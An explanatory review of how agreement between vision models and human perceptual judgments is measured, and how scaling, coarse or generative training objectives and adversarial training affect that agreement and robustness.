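# Training vision models on human perceptual judgments, compared with adversarial training and scaling

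## How is agreement between a vision model and people measured?

A vision model is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as a label ("dog"), a caption, or a score for how closely the image resembles another one. By some metrics, the best models now label ordinary photographs better than the best individual people. They still group images differently from people and make mistakes that people would not make. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people say that the starfish does not belong. Most vision models pick the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as background color and texture.

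Researchers have tried three ways to close the gap between vision models and people. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answers the same when an algorithm slightly alters images to cause errors. Scaling means building larger models and training them on larger, more varied datasets. The third approach trains models directly on human judgments about images, such as which picture in a set does not belong.

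Which approach works best depends on what is measured. Agreement with people and reliability on unusual images are separate quantities, and each has several tests that can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Representations and similarity

A vision model converts an image into a list of numbers, or vector, that later stages of the model use. This vector is called a representation or embedding. The mid-sized version of the Vision Transformer, currently the most common design, uses 768 numbers. One can picture each image as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where two photographs of sheep lie close together and far from a photograph of a cake.

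Two formulas turn a pair of representation vectors into a similarity score. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, $x^\top y = \sum_k x_k y_k$. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions and falls between −1 and 1.

The similarity formula can change which images count as closest. If three images have the representations A = (1, 0), B = (1, 0.2) and C = (5, 5), the dot products are 1 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. B and C are then the closest pair, mostly because C is a long vector. The cosine similarities are 0.98 for A and B, 0.71 for A and C, and 0.83 for B and C, which makes A and B the closest pair. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity nearly always agreed with human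 choices at least as well as the dot product did. It also found that representations from early layers agreed with people less well than those from the last layers. A score for human agreement therefore depends on the layer and the similarity formula as well as the model.

### The odd-one-out task

Cognitive scientists have long studied similarity by showing people three images and asking which one differs most from the other two. Unlike a rating task, this doesn't require people to interpret a numerical scale in the same way, or to put a number on a resemblance at all. Choosing the odd one out also shows which two images a person finds most alike, so researchers get a model's choice by computing the three pairwise similarities, finding the most similar pair, and taking the remaining image. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human one.

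For training, a bare choice is not enough, because a training procedure needs to know how far off a wrong answer was. The usual solution is the softmax function, which converts the three similarities into probabilities. For images $i$, $j$ and $k$, with $S_{ij}$ the similarity of $i$ and $j$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ are the closest pair is

$$p(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

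Suppose the images show a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and the similarities are 2 for cat and dog, 1 for dog and candelabra, and 0 for cat and candelabra. The exponentials of these similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each pair's exponential by this total gives the probability that the image outside the pair is the odd one out, which is about 0.67 for the candelabra, 0.24 for the cat and 0.09 for the dog.

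Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the pair that people chose. If people put the cat and dog together, the penalty is 0.41, and if they put the cat with the candelabra, it is 2.41. Adjusting the model to reduce the average penalty over many triplets brings its similarities closer to the human ones.

Some methods divide all three similarities by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 would flatten the probabilities in the example to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The candelabra remains the most likely choice, so odd-one-out accuracy does not change. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy even if one gives nearly all the probability to its choice every time and the other spreads it almost evenly across the three options. This is one reason some studies also compare a model's uncertainty with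 people's hesitation.

### THINGS and its noise ceiling

THINGS is the largest collection of odd-one-out choices, and most of the work on human similarity judgments is based on it. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people over images of 1,854 concrete objects with common English names, with one image per object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the participants came from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and that those who gave their age were 37 on average. The dataset covers less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of these objects.

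Random guessing gets one triplet in three right, or 33.3%. The highest achievable score is harder to determine because people disagree with each other. Almost everyone shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra will pick the candelabra as the odd one out, but there is no obvious answer for a knife, a table and a candelabra. When people choose differently, a model can't agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model can be expected to reach given this disagreement.

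To estimate the ceiling, the THINGS researchers gave the same 1,000 randomly chosen triplets to many people, found the most popular choice for each triplet, and averaged the share of people who made that choice. An early set with 25 answers per triplet gave 67.2%. Hebart and colleagues report values between 67.7% and 68.9% for their sets, and much of the later literature uses 66.7%. These differences are too small to matter. A model that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

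The estimate is slightly too high, as Hebart and colleagues point out, because it always uses the most popular choice in the sample. If people were split evenly over three images, the most popular image would still get ten or eleven of 25 answers by chance, well over a third. Hebart and colleagues also showed individuals the same triplet twice, with 16 to 20 others in between, and the two answers agreed 86.3% of the time. Memory may explain some of that agreement, but a good part of the apparent noise in THINGS probably comes from stable differences between people. The ceiling of about 67% applies to a model that must give one answer for everybody.

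Hebart and colleagues fitted 66 numbers per object directly to the human choices, without using the images, and predicted 64.1% of the choices held back for testing. By this practical benchmark, a vision model that predicts more than 60% is close to the best result anyone has obtained from the data.

Some noise ceilings can be exceeded. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected a smaller odd-one-out dataset called Levels from 473 people, five of whom saw each triplet. To calculate the ceiling, they compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four and averaged the matches. But they scored models against the majority answer. Majority answers are less noisy than one person's answers, so a model can match them more often than a typical person does. A score above this kind of ceiling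 means that the model predicts the group's answers well, but it doesn't mean that the model is more humanlike than a person.

### Comparing whole similarity matrices

Other human datasets record similarity for every pair in a set of images. In the multi-arrangement task, people drag pictures around a screen until the distances reflect how alike the objects are. In rating studies, they score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. Averaging over participants gives a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per image. In representational similarity analysis, researchers compute a second matrix from a model's representations of the same images and check whether the two matrices rank the pairs in the same order.

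Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman rank correlation. They list every distinct pair of images, rank the pairs from least to most similar according to people and again according to the model, and correlate the two rankings. One dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues used in 2022 has 118 images, which make 6,903 pairs. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Suppose people rate the similarity of three pairs as 9, 6 and 1, and the model's cosine similarities are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. The correlation is 1 because the order is the same, even though the model's values hardly differ. If the model reversed the first two pairs, the correlation would fall to 0.5.

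Comparing ranks is convenient because human ratings and cosine similarities have no common unit. However, a rank correlation of 0.60 on a rating dataset can't be compared with an accuracy of 60% on THINGS, so a claim that a model became "more aligned" means little unless the reader knows which of the two measures increased.

### Four kinds of human data

The datasets also differ in what they asked people to judge:

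- Semantic similarity concerns what objects are and how they relate, as in THINGS, where a fox goes with a cat.
- Visual appearance concerns which of two variations looks more like a reference image, taking in layout, pose and color, as in NIGHTS.
- Low-level distortion concerns how visible a blur, a color shift or a compression artifact is in a small patch of an image, as in BAPPS.
- Important image regions are the parts of a picture that people mark as helping them to recognize the object, as in ClickMe.

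These measures capture different kinds of agreement and are not interchangeable. Muttenthaler and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier studies had found the best match to human judgments of distortion in the middle layers of small networks, whereas the best match to odd-one-out choices is in the final layers. What the odd-one-out task measures also depends on the instructions. THINGS participants received no criterion and used their own. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* adapted the task for 190 object concepts and had people judge by appearance, by concept and function, or by context.

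The selection of triplets also affects what the test measures. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) observe in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that three objects drawn at random from THINGS rarely belong to the same category. People's choices therefore mostly reflect broad groupings such as animals, food and vehicles. They carry much less information about finer distinctions, such as which of two terriers looks more like a third, so a model can do well on THINGS even if it is poor at making those distinctions.

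### Tests of generalization and robustness

The remaining tests measure whether a model labels images correctly under difficult conditions, and they don't use human similarity judgments. Most are based on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly.

Few-shot accuracy measures how much a representation helps with a new task. Researchers freeze the model, train a simple classifier on its representations of a few labeled images per class (often one, five or ten), and test it on many new images. Given one photograph per bird species, the classifier can succeed only if the representation already places birds of the same species near each other.

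Other tests introduce a distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test images. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) grouped ImageNet classes into broader ones and randomly split the members of each group into a training set and a test set. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The four tasks, Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Non-living-26, are named for their number of broad classes. Standard models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people's fell only a little. The two results are not fully comparable, because people sorted images into only two groups at a time, while models chose among 13 to 30. The human test does show that the task can still be solved from the images alone after the shift, because participants never learned the names of the groups. Results for models already trained on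 all of ImageNet need more caution, because only the final classifier was trained without Dalmatians and the rest of the network had already been trained on them.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built this new test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the ranking of models stayed almost exactly the same, so a model that improves on ImageNet will normally improve on ImageNet-V2 too. ImageNet-R is a larger shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced this set of 30,000 artistic renditions, such as cartoons, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

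ImageNet-C tests models on corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) groups the 15 types of corruption into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and applies each type at five severities. The follow-up, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), warns against training on the same corruptions, because that would make a model look more robust than it is.

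ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs, although the "A" stands for "adversarial". To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes and removed every one that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. A second filter, which limited how often the same confusion could appear, left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of these by hand. They estimated human accuracy on the full set at about 90%, while a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. The photographs are difficult because of odd angles, clutter and misleading backgrounds, such as a hummingbird feeder that a model classifies as a hummingbird.

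An adversarial attack in the usual sense is a calculation. The attacker starts from an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly and searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the model err, subject to a limit on its size:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ defines the size of a change to an image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no color value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, for example 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the model still gets right. It can be interpreted only with the norm, the limit and the strength of the search, since a weak search can miss harmful changes.

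A gain on ImageNet-A is therefore not evidence of resistance to computed attacks. Limited evidence from Hendrycks and colleagues suggests that resistance to attacks doesn't improve ImageNet-A scores either. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68% there, against 2.17% for the ordinary one. Both models fail almost completely, and the difference of about 37 photographs is too small to show that adversarial training does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. The separation is less clear for corrupted images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue from theory and experiment that errors under attack and errors under random noise have the same origin, and that progress on one should bring progress on the other. If they are right, a method that improves ImageNet-C scores may also be relevant to attacks, unlike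 one that improves only ImageNet-A scores.

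## Do larger models and more varied data bring vision closer to human judgment?

Scaling usually changes several things at once. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), its training images and its training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve). If CLIP agrees better with people, any of these three differences could be the reason. To separate their effects, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one of them. The answer also depends on which kind of agreement with people they measure.

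### Odd-one-out choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) measured odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS for a wide range of existing networks, including ImageNet classifiers, models trained without labels, models trained on images with text, and a giant Vision Transformer trained on Google's private JFT-3B dataset. A network's ImageNet accuracy barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.099). The task format doesn't explain this, because better ImageNet classifiers did do better on similar triplets that the researchers built using the broad classes of CIFAR-100, a labeled dataset, instead of human answers.

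Agreement with people varied substantially among networks that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) but different training objectives. It hardly changed when only the architecture differed, even though ImageNet accuracy varied considerably. The objective also mattered among models trained without labels. Two that learned either by reordering the shuffled pieces of a photograph or by working out how far it had been rotated agreed with people much less than the others.

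Classifiers trained on larger and more diverse datasets than ImageNet agreed with people substantially better, and so did models trained on images with text. The image-and-text models also used a different training objective, but the classifiers' improvement suggests that data helps on its own. Muttenthaler and colleagues still concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough to match human judgment. Among the image-and-text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people less.

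In the 2024 AligNet study, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested three sizes of Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. The small one matched 39.3% of human choices on THINGS, the mid-sized one 34.9% and the large one 34.8%. The two larger models were barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. DINOv2, a mid-sized Vision Transformer trained without labels on a much larger collection of images, reached 51.2%, a little over halfway from guessing to the noise ceiling. The three classifiers show no sign that size helps, but they are too few to show that it does harm, especially as the two larger ones differ by only a tenth of a point.

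These classifiers do well on some odd-one-out tasks. On Levels, which groups triplets by how broad a distinction they require, the large classifier scored 93.7% on triplets that depend on the boundary between two categories, but the mid-sized one scored 36.1% on triplets of broadly different things.

The usual training objective probably explains much of this. A classifier's penalty has the same logarithmic form as the one for odd-one-out choices, but it depends only on the probability of the correct label. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "terrier" for a photograph of a terrier, the penalty is 0.36 whether the remaining 0.3 goes to "Dalmatian" or to "fire truck". The objective doesn't reward the model for placing dogs near other dogs and far from trucks, so any such grouping is a by-product. Extra parameters let a network reduce the same penalty further, but they don't add information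 about which categories are similar.

Large multimodal models, which handle text and images together, are a harder test of this explanation because their training includes a lot of language about how things relate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on the coarse triplets of Levels, compared with 57.4% for DINOv2. Across all the levels, it and the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models. Models fitted to human-like similarities scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on the coarse triplets, above the noise ceiling of 61.9%. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

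Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested models trained on Ecoset, an image collection designed to be closer to the objects that matter in people's lives, and these models had severe difficulty matching human similarity judgments. On the odd-one-out task, increasing model size alone does not help, and large, varied datasets help but still leave a gap between models and people.

### Training on eight classes instead of a thousand

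If training on a thousand classes is part of the problem, broader classes should improve agreement with human judgment without a larger model or more data. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by training networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 classes.

To make the labels, they ran every photograph through an existing network, usually CLIP or the much older AlexNet, and found the principal components of the representations. These are the directions along which the images vary most. Splitting the images at the median of the first component gives two classes, a second split gives four, and a third gives eight. With three splits, an image's label is

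$$y = 4b_1 + 2b_2 + b_3$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if the image lies above the median on component $j$ and 0 otherwise. An image above the median on the first and third components but not the second belongs to class 5. In CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separates big cats from fruit on branches.

Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from scratch on about a million photographs, changing only the labels. Their main network was a simple one similar to AlexNet, with five convolutional layers. They used representational similarity analysis to compare each network with the 66 numbers per object that Hebart and colleagues had fitted to the THINGS choices. To avoid inflating the scores, they picked each network's best layer using 370 objects and reported that layer's score on the other 1,484.

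The network trained on eight coarse classes derived from CLIP agreed with people better than the same network trained on 1,000 classes, and the advantage held for 82% of the objects. It also scored higher than all ten pretrained models tested, including CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Networks trained on coarse labels for just 10,000 photographs, ten per ImageNet category, still beat the 1,000-class network trained on the full million. Coarse labels also matched or beat the usual labels in three larger architectures, including a Vision Transformer.

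CLIP learned from far more data than ImageNet contains, and its knowledge shaped the labels, so scale may contribute indirectly. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that a three-bit label can reflect much more than three bits of knowledge. However, labels derived from AlexNet, which had trained only on ImageNet, also beat the 1,000 classes. So did eight handmade classes that combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These did slightly worse than the CLIP-derived labels, so CLIP's training may add something, but the basic effect doesn't depend on it. Coarseness alone is not enough, since labels based on raw pixel values led to weak agreement with recordings from human and monkey visual cortex.

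The comparison with the pretrained models is less secure than the comparison with the 1,000-class network. Mehta and Bonner didn't test the differences from the pretrained models for statistical significance, and those models differ from theirs in many ways. THINGS also suits the method, because the broad groupings that decide most of its triplets are close to what the coarse labels teach. Training on eight classes does little to make a network distinguish two breeds of terrier. Mehta and Bonner measured classification accuracy only on each network's own classes. They accept that recognizing finer categories requires further learning, and suggest teaching broad distinctions first and fine ones afterwards. For now, their result is more useful for understanding what produces agreement on THINGS than for building a generally useful model.

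### How visible a distortion is

Scaling makes vision models agree less with human judgments of low-level distortions. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested models from a public collection of more than 50,000 Vision Transformers, which other researchers had trained with different model sizes, amounts of data and settings. They used TID2013, a dataset of 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths. This gives 3,000 pairs of an original and a distorted copy, and people had rated the visual quality of each pair. For each model, the researchers measured the distance between its representations of the two images in each pair, then computed the rank correlation between these distances and the human ratings.

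Larger models matched human judgments of distortion less closely. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made hardly any difference when the total number of images shown stayed the same. Showing the same images more often reduced agreement with human judgments, most of all in the largest models, which had 24 layers. In general, models that classified ImageNet more accurately matched human judgments less closely.

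Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute the effect of repeated exposure to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training images. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because two standard remedies for it also lowered agreement: data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, and regularization, which includes methods such as randomly switching off parts of the network.

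A simpler explanation is that classification rewards a model for ignoring distortions. A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labeled a dog, so a well-trained classifier represents the sharp and blurred versions similarly, and the distance between them no longer reflects how visible the blur is. Augmentation directly trains models to ignore such changes. If this is right, some of the lost agreement with human judgment may be confined to the end of the network. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used only the final output of each model's encoder, not the middle layers, where small networks match distortion judgments best. A large model may still represent the blur in earlier layers.

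### Errors on distorted images

The strongest evidence in favor of scale concerns a different question about distorted images, namely whether models and people misclassify the same ones. Two observers can have identical accuracy and still fail on different images, so researchers use a measure called error consistency, or Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

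Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model each classify 80% of the images correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 80% of the images, kappa is 0.12 divided by 0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa between two people is typically about 0.39.

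*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) found that models trained on very large datasets had narrowed the gap on distorted images. In a review of this work, Muttenthaler and colleagues noted that networks trained on more data made somewhat more humanlike errors, while ImageNet models made very different errors from people. More data therefore helps here, but it has a negligible effect on judgments of how visible a distortion is. The two findings are compatible because a model that ignores blur will classify blurred images more reliably but give a poor estimate of how blurred they look.

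### Shape and texture

Larger datasets also make models rely less on texture. The standard test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had recognized the cat in the original picture. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture, and it is about 96% for people.

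*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) explains that the researchers made the comparison fair by showing people each image for only 200 milliseconds and then covering it with visual noise. The review also describes how ImageNet classification requires little information about shape. BagNet, a network that uses small local features and cannot encode an object's overall shape, resembled several standard networks in its errors and in the features it responded to.

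A rise in shape bias doesn't prove that a model has become good at recognizing shapes, because the measure only counts trials on which the model chose either the shape or the texture. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five top-performing networks classified images with conflicting shape and texture by shape on only 35% of trials and by texture on 27%, which gives a shape bias of about 56%. People instructed to classify by shape succeeded on 87% of trials. The networks had no such instructions, but that can't account for the gap, because they identified either the shape or the texture on only 62% of trials.

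Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, describes a larger 2026 comparison published in the journal *iScience*. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some were plain black silhouettes with no texture. Others showed only a texture such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but removed the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone. The study covered widely varying designs and training methods, so the weakness is not limited to small ImageNet classifiers.

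Researchers disagree about what would fix texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that more data will never cure it in purely feed-forward convolutional networks, an older family of designs that build up an image from small neighboring patches. Kayyam attributes the bias to the architecture and argues that only designs that combine information across the whole image can remove it. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) examined Vision Transformers trained by masked autoencoding, in which a model reconstructs hidden parts of an image from the visible ones. Their internal representations followed several of the Gestalt laws, the principles by which people group visual elements, such as separating a figure from its background and joining elements that lie close together. The paper attributes this to the training objective and not just to the architecture.

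### Changing only the objective

Reconstructing an image is a form of generative learning, in which a model learns what images are like instead of only how to label them. Some large generative models, including the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen, have high shape bias and make relatively humanlike errors, but they also learned from enormous collections of captioned pictures. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the training objective by training one type of network with different mixtures of generative learning and learning to label.

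The method relies on an identity from probability theory. For an image $x$ and a label $y$,

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term on the right rewards a correct label given the image, as in ordinary classification. The second rewards the model for treating realistic images as likely. Chang Ortega and colleagues computed both terms from the scores a classifier already produces for each label, so the network needs no additional parts. A softmax over the scores gives the label probabilities, and the sum of the scores' exponentials indicates how likely the image is. After a correction puts the two terms on a comparable scale, a number $\alpha$ sets the mixture, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for purely generative learning. The researchers trained 11 versions and compared them with people on six tests.

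| Test | What the model has to match | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | Image regions that people find important | 0.3 |
| Gloss | Human judgments of how shiny a surface is | 0.5 |
| Distorted images | Which images people misclassify | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape against texture | People's preference for shape | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| BAPPS | Judgments of small distortions | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10H | How people's labels are spread when an image is ambiguous | 0.8 |

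A mixture of generative learning and classification did best on every test. The purely generative model never learns any labels, so it is bound to do badly on tests that require them, and Chang Ortega and colleagues left it out of one analysis of shape bias for that reason. The comparison with pure classification is more informative, and adding some generative learning helped each time. The gloss result also contradicted an earlier study, which had found that a generative model predicted human gloss judgments better than a classifier and had credited generative learning. With the architecture held constant, the pure classifier beat the purely generative model, and an even mixture beat both of the models from the earlier study.

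On the images with conflicting cues, shape bias kept rising with $\alpha$ and approached 0.7 in the best mixtures, well above ResNet-50. This counts against the strongest version of Kayyam's argument, since the network was convolutional and only its objective changed, but it does not refute the argument, because 0.7 is still far from the human 96%. The ImageNet versions worked on compressed images from a separately trained autoencoder, but the autoencoder alone did worse than the mixtures, so it isn't the source of the gain. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Max Wolff and colleagues in which blurring the input of an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the advantage of generative models, so some of what looks like an understanding of shape may just be the loss of fine texture.

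Scale still mattered. The mixtures' errors were less humanlike than those of Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which fits the earlier evidence that large datasets help on distorted images. In the BAPPS visibility task, however, the leading classifiers were small, old networks. The best of them scored 58.4, just above the best mixture's 57.5.

The low optimum on ClickMe suggests that the regions people find important are mostly those that distinguish categories, so classification should get more of the weight. But when Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks in 2022, the most accurate ones tended to rely on regions less similar to the ones people use.

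## Does adversarial training make a model categorize images as people do?

Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the network the same and changed what it learned to predict. Adversarial training keeps both the network and the labels, and changes only the training images. A dog still looks like a dog to people if every color value shifts by one or two percent, so a model trained to ignore such shifts has at least one property in common with them. But it may still draw the line between dogs and cats in a different place than people do.

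### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss $L$, the penalty on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into a form with two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

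Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images and their labels. The inner problem, which the attacker solves, is to find the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss the most. The outer problem is to choose parameters that keep the loss low on the attacked images. If the loss is small for the worst $\delta$, it is small for every other allowed change.

For a large network, researchers can only approximate the inner problem. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which (despite its name) climbs toward a higher loss when used as an attack. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each step is

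$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The full procedure for one training image runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which shows for each color value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every color value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
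4. Bring any value that has gone past the limit back to the limit. This is the projection $\Pi$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the network on the resulting image with the original label.

Suppose the limit is 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, $\alpha$ is 2, and a color value of 100 starts at 101. If raising the value keeps increasing the loss, it moves to 103 and then to 105, which the projection reduces to 104.

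A search like this could easily get stuck at a weak attack. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so a single run probably finds an attack about as strong as this kind of search can find. Rare stronger attacks could still exist. Training with a seven-step attack also takes roughly eight times as much computation, because every update of the network needs seven extra gradient calculations.

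### The cost in clean accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images when training data was scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. They used a simple artificial task to show why this loss may be unavoidable.

In the task, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and a long list of numerical features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted very slightly toward the label, so it is almost useless alone. But if there are 10,000 of these weak features and each is shifted by 0.03, their mean is also shifted by 0.03 and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of this mean is right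 about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can make every weak feature lean by 0.03 toward the wrong label, which drops the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The same attack is too small to flip the first feature, which is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the weak features, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered data by almost five percentage points.

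Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their task. If the first feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier has a clean error rate of at most $e$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

For $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can get at most 76%. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the task.

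The proof doesn't show that classifying photographs is like this task. People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognize objects accurately and small changes to an image rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, a network that depends on fragile features will lose accuracy when it can't use them.

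Current robust models are substantially less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same architecture. The robust models averaged 73.1% clean accuracy, 8.5 points less than their counterparts, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Where possible, Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from the original training recipes instead of improved later ones, so the gap to the best current version of each network is probably larger.

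The ten most robust models in the comparison had a higher average clean accuracy, 77.9%. This is consistent with the trade-off, which concerns the same network trained in two ways. Across different networks, a better architecture or more data can improve both robustness and clean accuracy.

### What robust models respond to

If adversarial training removes features that people can't see, the remaining ones should look more familiar. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by displaying the gradient of the loss as a picture, in which the strongest pixels are those that most affect the model's answer. The picture looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They also attacked the models with much larger changes than those used in training. The attacked images still looked like noisy versions of the originals for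 ordinary networks, but often looked like members of another class for adversarially trained ones. The researchers judged these example images themselves, and they called the gradient experiments exploratory.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran controlled experiments to look for image changes that affect people but not the model, the reverse of what an adversarial attack finds. They gave a network a photograph and recorded the activations, or outputs, of its units at one stage. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. The model classifies the metamer as it does the photograph. If changes that don't affect the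 model don't affect people either, people should recognize the metamer too.

About 20 people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from the last stages of ordinary networks were nearly unrecognizable. The same was true for networks trained on larger datasets, without labels, or on images restyled to reduce texture bias. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize in every vision model tested. Training with random image changes of the same size did not, so the benefit depends on searching for harmful changes. People still recognized the late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

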